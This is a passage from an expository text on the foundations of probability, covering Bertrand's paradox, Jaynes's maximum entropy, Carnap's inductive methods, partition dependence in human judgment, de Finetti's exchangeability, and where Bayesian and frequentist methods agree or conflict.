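A more careful list does not always solve the problem. Suppose a factory cuts metal squares with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and the assessor knows nothing else about them. She wants the probability that the next square has a side of less than half a foot. If she assigns equal probabilities to equal ranges of length, the answer is 1/2. But a side of less than half a foot means an area of less than a quarter of a square foot, and the areas run from 0 to 1 square foot, so assigning equal probabilities to equal ranges of area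 gives 1/4.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses cubes, for which equal ranges of volume give a third answer, 1/8. If the assessor spreads her probability evenly over the kth power of the side, she gets (1/2)^k, which can be any number between 0 and 1, depending on k. Choosing between length and area is a frame choice, a choice of description that she has to make before the rules of probability can give her an answer. If she knew that a worker sets the blade by turning a dial marked in inches, she could choose sensibly, but she would then be using knowledge of the factory.

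Joseph Bertrand, from whom de Finetti took the example of the doctor, published a more famous puzzle of this kind in 1889. Someone draws a line at random across a circle. What is the probability that the chord, the part of the line inside the circle, is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that just fits in the circle? Bertrand gave three answers:

| What the assessor spreads evenly | Which chords are long enough | Probability |
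|---|---|---:|
| The chord's distance from the centre | Those less than half a radius from the centre | 1/2 |
| The chord's two ends, around the circumference | Those whose second end is on the third of the circumference opposite the first | 1/3 |
| The chord's midpoint, over the area of the circle | Those with a midpoint in the inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

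As with the squares, the answers 1/2 and 1/4 differ because one treats equal ranges of distance as equally likely and the other treats equal areas as equally likely. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed, and many later writers took the puzzle as proof that the principle of indifference was worthless.

### Jaynes's invariance argument

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, thought this went too far. Card players rely on the principle whenever they calculate the odds of a poker hand. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell used it to predict how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density. His prediction seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it. Jaynes proposed applying indifference to whole problems instead of to events, in keeping with his view that the same information should lead to the same probability.

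Jaynes restated Bertrand's question as one about tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. The question does not mention the circle's exact size or position, so he argued that if it has a definite answer, the answer must be the same for a slightly smaller circle or for one slightly to the side.

The answer 1/3 fails this test. Suppose the ends of the chords are spread evenly around a large circle, so that 1/3 of the chords are longer than the side of its triangle. A smaller circle has the same centre and is half as wide. About 48% of the straws that also cross the smaller circle make a chord in it that is longer than the side of its triangle. An assessor who says 1/3 for the large circle therefore cannot also say 1/3 for the small one.

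Jaynes showed that if the size of the circle makes no difference, the probability that a chord's midpoint is within a distance r of the centre of a circle of radius R must be

(r/R)^q,

where q is some positive number. A long chord has a midpoint within half a radius, so its probability is (1/2)^q. This allows both 1/2 (if q is 1) and 1/4 (if q is 2). Moving the circle sideways settles the matter, because straws whose midpoints are evenly spread over one circle do not have evenly spread midpoints when measured against an overlapping one. Only q = 1 works for both circles, so the answer is 1/2.

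Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by standing over a five-inch circle and tossing broom straws at it. The lengths of 128 chords agreed closely with the prediction, though Jaynes admitted that the result would be more convincing if other people reported it. He explained that clumsy throwers should get this result because any other pattern of straws would give different results on different circles. Someone who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to arrange that, though a precise machine could produce any pattern.

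The physicist Alon Drory objected that Jaynes's symmetries do not single out one answer. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015) quotes his claim that all three answers follow from "the exact same symmetries". For example, 1/3 could follow from them if someone spins a pointer at the centre of the circle twice and joins the two places where it stops. The probability of a long chord is then 1/3 for a circle of any size in any place, because the pointer moves with the circle. Jaynes's argument rules out 1/3 for straws that fall without regard to the circle, but Bertrand did not specify that the chords were made by straws.

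Jaynes granted that Bertrand's question could legitimately be read as incomplete, but defended his own reading as more useful. Shackel says in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are only two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to treat Bertrand's question as several questions that people have confused, as Louis Marinoff does. The other is to show that it was a single complete question, as Jaynes tried to do. Shackel argues that Marinoff's attempt fails. In practice, an assessor would ask whether somebody is tossing straws or spinning a pointer, and use the reply to choose which symmetries to apply.

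Jaynes also admitted that he could not solve von Mises's puzzle about wine and water. A mixture is at least half wine. What is the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine? If the assessor spreads her probability evenly over the share of wine, from 1/2 to 1, the answer is 1/2. If she spreads it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, from 0 to 1, the answer is 1/3, because a mixture that is three-quarters wine has a ratio of 1/3. Jaynes suspected that the question leaves so much unspecified that no answer can satisfy all the symmetries.

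### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's other method is for cases where the assessor knows the possibilities and a few facts that make them unequal. It uses entropy, Shannon's measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

If one possibility is certain, the entropy H is 0. If all n are equally probable, H has its highest value, log n, which is 1.79 for a die with natural logarithms. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the assessor considers every set of probabilities that fits the facts and chooses the one with the highest entropy. If she chose any other, in Jaynes's view, she would be assuming something she does not know.

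His standard example comes from lectures he gave in 1962. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces the wording. Someone has tossed a die many times and tells us only that the average number of spots was 4.5, not the 3.5 we would expect from an honest die. What is the probability of each face on the next toss? Many sets of probabilities have an average of 4.5:

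| Assumption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only 4 and 5 come up | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 come up equally often | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.39 |
| A weight behind the 1 makes the die favour the 6 | 0% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 40% | 1.50 |
| Maximum entropy | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% | 1.61 |

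In the maximum-entropy row, each probability is a fixed multiple of the one before. To see why, suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from the 3, half to the 2 and half to the 4, which leaves the average unchanged. If the entropy is already at its maximum, neither this shift nor its reverse can raise it, and that is possible only if p₂ × p₄ = p₃². The same holds for any three neighbouring faces, so the multiple is constant. It is about 1.45 for an average of 4.5. For an average of 3.5 it is 1, which gives every face 1/6, so the principle of indifference is a special case.

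People often defend this answer by counting. Of all the sequences of 1,000 tosses that average 4.5, the overwhelming majority contain the six faces in nearly these proportions. But this argument treats every sequence as equally probable, so it applies the principle of indifference again, to a longer list. Someone who suspects that the die has a hidden weight would not treat the sequences this way, and may prefer the third row of the table. Jaynes could accept this, because the suspicion is additional information.

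The calculation also does not use the number of tosses. If an ordinary-looking die showed a 3 and a 6 in only two tosses, the average would be 4.5, but most people would still give each face a probability of about 1/6. The method suits an assessor who treats the 4.5 as an established fact about the die.

Maximum entropy does not remove the original difficulty for a continuous quantity, such as the side of a square. If the assessor knows only the range, maximizing entropy spreads probability evenly over length or over area, depending on which one the assessor uses to describe the square, so the answer is still either 1/2 or 1/4. Jaynes's remedy was to look for an invariance argument first and use it to decide what counts as an even spread.

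### Carnap's languages

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to derive starting probabilities from logic. He began with a simple language with names for objects and words for their properties, and considered every complete description of the world in that language. With three pumps and the word "fails", there are eight descriptions, from "all three fail" to "none fails".

One option is to give each description a probability of 1/8. The assessor then never learns from experience. The first two pumps fail in two of the eight descriptions, and the third pump also fails in one of those two. So after seeing two failures, she still gives the third pump a probability of 1/2 of failing.

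In 1950 Carnap preferred to divide the probability equally among the possible numbers of failures, then divide each share equally among the descriptions with that number. None, one, two and three failures get 1/4 each. Only one description has three failures, so it gets the full 1/4, while each of the three descriptions with exactly two failures gets 1/12. The probability that the first two fail is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, so after seeing both fail, the assessor gives a third failure a probability of (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4. This agrees with Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula for learning from repeated cases.

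We cannot choose between these two lists by logic. Physicists faced a similar choice and settled it by experiment. If you toss two fair coins, the probability of "one of each" is 1/2, because it can happen in two of the four equally probable ways the coins can land. But if two photons can each be in one of two states of equal energy, physicists can predict correctly how light behaves only by treating "both in the first", "both in the second" and "one in each" as equally probable.

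Two years later Carnap described a whole range of methods that differ in a single number, λ (lambda). If the language distinguishes k kinds of outcome, and nᵢ of the n cases so far were of kind i, the probability that the next case is of kind i is

(nᵢ + λ/k) / (n + λ).

A larger λ makes the assessor more cautious about departing from equal shares. With λ = 0, she adopts the observed frequency, even after one case, and with a very large λ she hardly learns from the cases she observes. Lindley's fractions of 1/2 for an unfamiliar device and 100/200 for a coin correspond to λ = 2 and λ = 200.

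The answer also depends on k, and so on the language. Suppose that 3 of 40 similar pumps have failed. One engineer's language has only "fails" and "works", while another's has "motor fails", "other part fails" and "works". Their probabilities that the next pump fails are:

| Caution parameter λ | Two kinds of outcome | Three kinds of outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 10.3% |
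| 40 | 28.8% | 37.1% |
| Extremely large | 50% | 66.7% |

Before seeing any pumps, they would have said 50% and 66.7%, whatever positive value λ had. After seeing forty pumps, they would be within a percentage point of each other if λ is 2, but more than eight points apart if it is 40. Carnap compared choosing λ to choosing an instrument, which people may change if it works badly. That is sensible, but it means giving up the hope that logic alone would supply the starting numbers.

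### How lists influence people

In experiments, people tend to assign possibilities similar probabilities even when they have evidence that some are more likely than others. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that a typical assessor starts by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjusts too little. Psychologists call the result partition dependence, because the probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities.

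Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe these experiments in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*. In one, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study and advise on decisions for a living, forecast how many members the society would have in five years. Half gave probabilities for five ranges, with only one above 1,000. The other half were also given five ranges, but with four above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

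Another experiment tested business students who had already learned about probability and decision trees. They judged where two stock indices, the NASDAQ and the Jakarta Stock Index, would close at the end of the year. For one index, "4,000 or below" was a single range out of four. For the other, it was split into three of the four ranges. The median answers for "4,000 or below" were:

| Index | As one range | As three ranges, added up |
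|---|---:|---:|
| Jakarta | 25% | 75% |
| NASDAQ | 25% | 50% |

The students knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, and their median answers matched equal shares exactly. The effect was smaller but still large for the NASDAQ, which they knew more about. Each student wrote the name of an index above each set of ranges according to whether the last digit of their phone number was odd or even. They could therefore see that the ranges contained no information about either index, and had no reason to take them as a hint from an experimenter who knew more than they did.

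An older explanation is that people forget what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. When they removed causes such as a dead battery from the list, the probability people gave to "all other causes" rose by less than the removed causes had received when listed. Forgetting may contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Fox and Clemen asked people for the probability that a business school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Harvard, Stanford and two others in the question did not raise the probability people gave, but asking for a separate probability for each school raised the total.

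The wording of a question can have a similar effect without any list. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, the median was 15%, close to 1/7.

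Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of these tests with 603 Americans. The medians for Sunday were 24% and 15%. Participants also judged how likely a job applicant with a mixed recommendation letter was to get an offer, knowing that 10 of 100 applicants would get one. The median was 70% with the wording that suggested two possibilities and 50% with the other wording. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, notes that most of the effects were in the same direction as the originals but smaller.

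The new study found no effect of wording on choices. In the original, 23% of people who saw one wording and 11% who saw the other gave up a sure payment to bet that a certain share would rise more than 29 others. Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the original experiment paid some participants according to their choices and Ding and Feldman did not, so the results are not strictly comparable.

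There is better evidence that partition dependence persists when money is at stake. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Camerer, Sonnemann and colleagues, 2013) examines markets in which people trade tickets that pay out if an event occurs. The Journalist's Resource describes a laboratory experiment in which 192 people bet on financial, sporting and weather events. The researchers divided the possible results into four ranges, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another. In an example from Caltech, one group traded separate tickets on the Miami Heat basketball team winning 4–7 games and 8–11 games, while another traded a single ticket on 4–11. The prices of the two separate tickets added up to more than the price of the single ticket.

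Checking for coherence would not reveal this. The prices within each group could be consistent, and only someone who could trade with both groups could make a Dutch book. An assessor who sees only one list has the same problem, because her probabilities can add up to 1 and still depend a good deal on who wrote the list.

### Using more than one list

An assessor can guard against the influence of any one list by working through the problem with several. The engineer might first judge the probability of failure directly, then add up separate probabilities for the motor, the seals and other causes, and then judge it month by month. If she gets 15%, 25% and 20%, her judgments are incoherent, and she has to decide which answer her knowledge best supports. If the answers agree, the list probably had little influence. She can also avoid ready-made ranges, whose boundaries might suggest an answer.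 To forecast the pump's lifetime, she could name the time by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have failed, then divide the periods before and after that time into two equally likely parts each.

Giving a range instead of an exact probability does not remove the influence of the number of possibilities. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper probabilities also shifted with that number.

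An analyst can try to correct the numbers afterwards. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of the assessor's support for the event and a prior belief that gives each range an equal share. Suppose that the members of the Decision Analysis Society gave equal shares a weight of 1/4, and that their underlying probability of more than 1,000 members was 9.3%. With one range out of five above 1,000, they would say 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 9.3% = 12%. With four out of five, they would say 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 9.3% = 27%. These are the two medians in the experiment, both higher than the underlying 9.3%. The calculation does not test the model, because the weight and the underlying probability can always be chosen to fit two medians like these. The correction also fails for the Jakarta index,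 where equal shares explain the whole answer and there is no underlying belief to recover.

The best protection is more knowledge of how the event comes about, because it makes the assessor less inclined to divide probability equally among the possibilities she happens to list, and gives her reasons to prefer one list to another. Once she has chosen a list and can find no relevant difference between its possibilities, she must give them equal probabilities. If she gives one face of an ordinary die a probability of 1/2, she has to explain why. But symmetry does not justify her choice to list faces, lengths or causes of failure. She has to defend that choice with what she knows about dice, factories and pumps.

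## Learning from frequencies, and where frequentists and Bayesians agree

Suppose the engineer gives "fails" and "works" equal probabilities, then learns that 3 of 40 similar pumps failed within a year. Almost everyone would advise her to lower her probability of failure from 50% to somewhere near 7.5%. A frequentist would justify this by saying that pumps of this kind have a failure rate, and the record is evidence of what it is. De Finetti could not give that reason, because he denied that there was a true rate to discover. Nor is coherence enough to justify the change. An assessor who gives every possible sequence of failures and successes the same probability is coherent, but her probability that the next pump fails stays at 50% whatever the record.

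Expected frequencies follow easily from probabilities. If the engineer gives each of the next 100 pumps a 10% probability of failing, the rules of probability commit her to expecting 10 failures on average. Predicting future frequencies from past ones is harder. *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) explains that de Finetti treated these as separate problems and solved the harder one by adding a judgment about the order of the cases.

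### Exchangeability

A series of cases is exchangeable for an assessor if she gives the same probability to any two sequences of results that differ only in their order. If the engineer judges three pumps exchangeable, her probability for a sequence depends only on how many fail, so she must give the same probability to "only the first fails", "only the second fails" and "only the third fails". She may give "all three fail" any probability that is coherent with the rest.

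Exchangeable cases do not have to be independent. If the engineer thought the pumps were independent, with a failure probability she already knew, she would learn nothing about the next pump from the results of 40 others. Carnap's preferred method treats cases as exchangeable but not independent. It gives descriptions with the same number of failures the same probability, but each failure makes the next one more probable.

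*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that for de Finetti, exchangeability expressed the assessor's information rather than a physical property of the series. If the engineer learns that the first 20 pumps came from a factory that has since closed, the order begins to matter to her, although the pumps haven't changed. She also has to judge whether her new pump belongs in the series, which is the problem of choosing a reference class.

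Sometimes the order of observations is obviously informative. De Finetti imagined listing a country's births by date while infant mortality falls steadily towards zero. The limiting frequency of infant deaths is then zero, but an insurance company that used it to set this year's premiums would charge too little. He used the example against the frequentist definition of probability, and it also shows why nobody should judge such a series exchangeable.

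He also considered a series in which favourable and unfavourable results alternate perfectly. Someone who judges the series exchangeable must make the same prediction as after an irregular series with the same totals. Most people would expect the alternation to continue, which means they never fully judged the series exchangeable and gave some probability to a pattern, even if they had not thought about it.

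Judging tosses exchangeable can rule out opinions that coherence alone allows. The gambler who thought tails was "due" gave two tosses a probability of 0.2 of matching. His numbers for two tosses are exchangeable, because he found heads-tails and tails-heads equally probable. But among any three tosses, at least two must match, because there are only two possible results. If the gambler judges three tosses exchangeable, each of the three pairs has the same probability of matching, so that probability must be at least 1/3. He therefore cannot keep his 0.2 and also judge three tosses exchangeable. For an infinite exchangeable series, the probability that two tosses match is at least 1/2, which rules out the belief that heads makes tails more likely.

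### The representation theorem

Suppose the engineer judges a batch of N pumps exchangeable. If someone told her that exactly M of them would fail, she would find every arrangement of M failures equally probable. Her problem would be the same as drawing balls without replacement from an urn of N balls, M of them red. She does not know M, so she averages over its possible values, weighting each by how probable she finds it. So far she has not needed an unknown failure rate, only M, which somebody could eventually find by counting the failures.

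Now let the batch grow. Taking a few balls out of an enormous urn hardly changes the proportion of red ones, so each draw has nearly the same probability, θ = M/N, of being red. For an infinite exchangeable series, the probability of any particular sequence with s failures among n pumps is

P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dF(θ).

The expression θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) is the probability of the sequence if each pump fails independently with probability θ. F describes how the engineer spreads her probability over the possible values of θ, and the integral averages the expression using those weights. De Finetti's representation theorem states that every infinite exchangeable series of yes-or-no events has such an F. Jules Haag had defined exchangeable events at a congress in 1924 and published an incomplete proof. De Finetti presented his theorem in 1928 without knowing of Haag's work.

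A simple F shows how the engineer learns. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to a failure rate of 10% and 1/2 to a rate of 30%. Her probability that the first pump fails is 20%. Her probability that the first two both fail is the average of 0.1² and 0.3², which is 5%. If the first pump fails, then by the formula for conditional probability she must give the second a 5/20, or 25%, probability of failing. Her probability rises from 20% because the first failure makes the higher rate more plausible.

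So anyone who judges an infinite series exchangeable reasons as if the cases had a fixed but unknown rate, with F as the prior for that rate. The result extends from yes-or-no events to measurements. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) describes coherent exchangeable prediction as equivalent to Bayesian updating of beliefs about an unknown probability distribution, assuming the usual addition rule for infinite lists of mutually exclusive events.

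De Finetti also proved that the assessor must expect her forecasts to approach the observed frequency. If R of the first n pumps fail, then in her own opinion the difference between R/n and her probability that the next pump fails will almost certainly approach zero as n grows. He could therefore deny that true failure rates exist and still tell people to count failures. In *The notion of subjective probability*, Galavotti says that exchangeability connects frequency with degree of belief, and that this made the subjective theory credible to statisticians.

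Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, goes further and argues that only the subjective view explains why people should use frequencies to estimate probabilities. That seems too strong, because a frequentist can assume that the pumps fail independently and at the same rate, and the law of large numbers then makes the observed frequency a good guide to that rate. De Finetti's advantage is that he starts from a judgment about order that the engineer can examine, not from a rate that nobody can observe directly. But neither argument guarantees that future pumps will resemble past ones. The theorem is about what the engineer must expect, and she will be wrong if the manufacturer secretly switches to cheaper steel next month.

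### Whether the unknown rate is real

De Finetti thought θ was a hidden fact only in some cases. An urn has a real unknown proportion, because someone can open it and count the balls, but a bent coin has nothing similar to open. The engineer can talk about the coin's "unknown probability" while she does the calculation, but in de Finetti's view there is no further fact for her to be right or wrong about. She judges the coin tosses exchangeable because the conditions stay similar from one trial to the next, as they do with the urn.

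A believer in chance may argue that we judge tosses of a coin exchangeable only because the coin has the same tendency every time. This kind of explanation is natural for tritium atoms. The representation theorem shows that an assessor can make all the same predictions without it, so the usefulness of calculating with an unknown chance is not by itself evidence that chance exists. The theorem does not rule out the explanation, however.

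The theorem gives subjectivists a way to challenge the physicist who assigns a tritium atom a 50% probability of decaying within a year. If he judges the atoms exchangeable and knows the records of vast numbers of decays, he can still say 50% only if his F practically excluded rates near 5.5% from the start. They can then ask him why he was so sure before he had seen any data.

### Finite series

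The theorem requires a series that could continue forever, and a finite exchangeable series can behave differently. Suppose a batch has 50 pumps, and the manufacturer tells the engineer that exactly 5 have a defective seal but doesn't know which. She inspects 40 and finds 3 defective seals. The remaining 10 pumps include 2 more, so her probability that the next pump is defective is 20%. If she had found all 5, it would be 0. Each defect she finds makes another less probable, which can never happen if the cases have an unknown fixed rate.

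The problem is small when the assessor looks at only a small part of a long series. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that if n cases are exchangeable and each has c possible results, the probabilities for the first k cases are within 2ck/n of some average over fixed rates. For 40 pumps out of 10,000, each with two possible results, the limit is 2 × 2 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.016, so the engineer can use the infinite formula for any question about those 40 pumps and be off by at most 1.6 percentage points. For 40 pumps out of 50, the limit is greater than 1 and so gives no guarantee about the size of the error.

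### Three failures in forty

To get a number from the record, the engineer needs an F. Laplace used the uniform prior, which gives equal probabilities to equal ranges of θ, so that a rate between 20% and 50% has a probability of 30%. The integral for a particular sequence then works out as

s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!,

where s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1. The observed sequence, with 3 failures in 40, has a probability of 3! × 37! / 41!. The same sequence followed by another failure has a probability of 4! × 37! / 42!. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that the next pump fails, which is 4/42, or about 9.5%.

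In general, after s failures in n cases, the probability that the next case is a failure is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The engineer reasons as if she had seen one failure and one success before the record arrived. If pumps keep failing at 7.5%, those two imaginary pumps soon have little effect on her estimate. She would say 7.7% after 30 failures in 400, and 7.52% after 300 in 4,000.

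Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Counting 5,000 years of history, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Critics have often made fun of this, but the rule applies to a person who knows only the count, and Laplace immediately added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

The engineer also knows more than the count. With a uniform prior, she would have to consider a failure rate above 80% as probable as one below 20% before seeing the record, but no one would sell pumps that failed more than 80% of the time. If she judges her experience with other makes to be worth about as much as 20 cases with 3 failures, she can use a prior that adds those cases to the 40 in the record, which also had 3 failures. Her probability of failure is then (3 + 3)/(20 + 40), or 10%.

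Some priors prevent learning. If F gives all its probability to θ = 1/2, the series is still exchangeable, but the engineer will say 50% after any record. The theorem that forecasts approach the observed frequency still applies to her, because she is certain that half of the pumps will fail. She gave any other frequency a probability of 0, so the theorem does not guarantee that her forecasts will approach it. To learn from any frequency, she has to give some probability to every range of rates, however narrow. Coherence does not require this, but it is hard to think of a good reason not to do it.

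### Where the two schools give the same numbers

A frequentist would estimate the failure rate at 3/40, or 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 20.4% by the standard exact method. With a uniform prior, the middle 95% of the engineer's posterior probability lies between 2.7% and 19.9%. The difference would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to buy a standby pump. With 300 failures in 4,000, both intervals are 6.7% to 8.4%.

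In some problems the two schools agree exactly. Suppose the engineer measures the flow through a pump 16 times and gets an average of 10 litres per second. She knows that single measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the actual flow, with a standard deviation of 2. The average of 16 measurements varies less, with a standard deviation of 2/√16 = 0.5, called its standard error. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time, so the frequentist 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or 9.02 to 10.98.

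A Bayesian with a flat prior, which treats all possible flows alike, gets the same interval because the height of the bell curve depends only on the distance between the average and the actual flow. A frequentist holds the flow fixed and considers how the average would vary around it, while a Bayesian holds the observed average fixed and considers which flows are plausible, but both use the same distances.

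The agreement extends to a common kind of test. Suppose someone had claimed that the flow is 9 or less. A frequentist calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the claim is true. If the flow is exactly 9, an average of 10 or more has a probability of 2.3%. For a Bayesian with a flat prior, the probability that the flow is 9 or less, given the measurements, is also 2.3%. Students are taught not to confuse these two probabilities, which can differ in other problems.

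A flat prior is not strictly a probability distribution, because equal weights along an infinite line add up to infinity. It is a convenient substitute for a very broad prior. If the engineer had expected a flow of about 8, with a standard deviation of 10, her interval would be 9.02 to 10.97. With a prior standard deviation of only 0.5, it would be 8.31 to 9.69, and she and the frequentist would really disagree.

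### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

More data usually remove such disagreements. The theorem that establishes this bears the names of the Russian mathematician Sergei Bernstein and the frequentist von Mises. It states that as the number of cases n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the frequentist's best estimate, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(n I(θ₀)).

Here θ₀ is the true value of the unknown quantity, and I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one case reveals about it. The best estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. For pump failures the standard deviation is √(θ₀(1 − θ₀)/n), which is also the frequentist's standard error. A Bayesian's 95% interval therefore becomes, approximately, a 95% confidence interval. In its usual form the theorem has these conditions:

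- The cases are independent and come from one of the distributions in the assumed model.
- The number of unknown quantities is finite and does not grow with the data.
- Different values of those quantities lead to different results, so that enough data can tell them apart.
- The true value is not at the edge of its range, the model varies smoothly around it, and the Fisher information there is positive.
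- The prior has a continuous density that is greater than 0 at the true value.

Each condition can fail in practice. If a kind of pump never fails, its failure rate is 0, which is at the edge of the range. A model that gives every pump its own failure rate adds an unknown with each pump. If several pumps share a power supply and tend to fail together, the cases are not independent, and Bayesians and frequentists who assume they are will both report intervals that are too narrow. Agreement between the two schools therefore does not prove that either is right.

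De Finetti would also have objected to the phrase "true value". A subjectivist can still use the theorem to describe how her opinions would change if the data behaved as though they came from some fixed θ₀.

### Two readings of one interval

Even when the Bayesian and frequentist intervals are identical, they mean different things. The Bayesian means that, given her prior and these 16 measurements, the flow has a 95% probability of being between 9.02 and 10.98. The frequentist means that the method produces intervals that contain the actual flow in 95% of repeated experiments, and assigns no probability to whether this particular interval contains it.

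In a well-known kind of example, a faulty scale reads either 1 gram too high or 1 gram too low, with equal probability each time. Someone weighs an object twice. If the readings differ, she reports the weight halfway between them, and if they match, she subtracts 1 gram from the shared reading. The readings differ half the time, and her answer is then always right. When they match, her answer is right half the time, so the method is right in 75% of repetitions.

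If the readings are 9 and 11 grams, the weight is certainly 10 grams, and reporting "75% confidence" would be absurd. If both readings are 11, a Bayesian with no reason to prefer 10 grams to 12 would say 50%. Many frequentists accept this criticism and would count only repetitions that match the actual data in whether the two readings agree. But deciding which features of the data should define the repetitions also requires judgment. This problem does not arise with the 16 flow measurements, because the data give no reason to consider some intervals more reliable than others.

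### When the tossing stops

Frequentists and Bayesians disagree more sharply about experimental plans. Suppose a colleague tosses a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and asks whether the coin favours heads. The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that heads has a probability of 1/2.

To calculate the p-value, a frequentist has to know what else could have happened. If the colleague planned 12 tosses, the results at least as extreme are 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads. These account for 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of the 4,096 equally probable sequences, so the p-value is 0.073. If the colleague planned to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are those in which the third tail takes 12 tosses or more. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which is true of 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. By the common 5% standard,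 the same 12 tosses are significant only if the colleague planned to stop at the third tail.

A Bayesian gets the same answer under both plans. If heads has a probability of θ, the probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan is to toss 12 times and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan is to stop at the third tail. The 220 and the 55 do not depend on θ, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior, the probability that θ is 1/2 or less is 4.6% in both cases, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 10/14, or 71%.

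Bayesians find it strange that a plan in the colleague's head should affect what we learn about a coin from 12 tosses. If the colleague had forgotten the plan, or if two colleagues had tossed the coin together with different plans, a frequentist would have no definite p-value to report. *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) sums up the Bayesian position as the rule that you have to condition on what you see.

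That rule is consistent with the Monty Hall problem, where the contestant has to know how the host chose a door. The host's choice depends on where the car is, which the contestant cannot see, whereas the colleague's decision to stop depends only on tosses that everyone has seen. If the colleague had instead repeated the whole experiment several times and shown only the best run, a Bayesian would have to take that into account too.

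Frequentists defend their attention to plans by pointing to researchers who keep collecting data until they get the result they want. Suppose someone tests a true null hypothesis at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result. The probability of a false alarm is then about 19%. With no limit on the number of batches, a false alarm is eventually certain. A p-value that ignores the plan doesn't reflect this higher risk, which journals and drug regulators have good reason to want to know about.

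*Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* quotes the astronomer Bill Jefferys, who maintains that "sampling to a foregone conclusion" does not happen in the Bayesian world. Mathematics supports him for tests of an exact null hypothesis with ordinary priors. If the null is true, the probability that the data will ever favour the alternative by 20 to 1 is at most 1/20, however long the researcher continues. But the claim does not hold for every Bayesian method. With a flat prior, the 95% interval for a normal mean is the same as the frequentist one, so a researcher who samples until it excludes 0 is certain to succeed. A Bayesian who used a flat prior must then either accept that interval at face value or admit that the prior did not represent her opinion.

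### Lindley's paradox

In 1957 Dennis Lindley described a conflict between frequentist and Bayesian tests that grows with the sample size. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, notes that Jeffreys had already set out the facts in 1939. Suppose a researcher takes 10,000 measurements, each with a variance of 1, to test whether a treatment has any effect. The standard error of the average is then 0.01. If the average effect is 0.0196, it is 1.96 standard errors from 0 (z = 1.96). The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.05, and a frequentist using the 5% level would reject the hypothesis of no effect.

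A Bayesian also has to state what the alternative predicts. Suppose that if there is an effect, its size has a normal prior around 0 with a variance of 1. The data then favour the null over the alternative by a factor of

√(1 + n) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)),

which is 14.7, or about 15 to 1. This ratio is called the Bayes factor. If the researcher at first gave the null a probability of 1/2, she must now raise it to about 94%. The table keeps the p-value at 0.05 and changes only the number of cases:

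| Cases | Average effect | Factor in favour of the null |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 14.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 147 |

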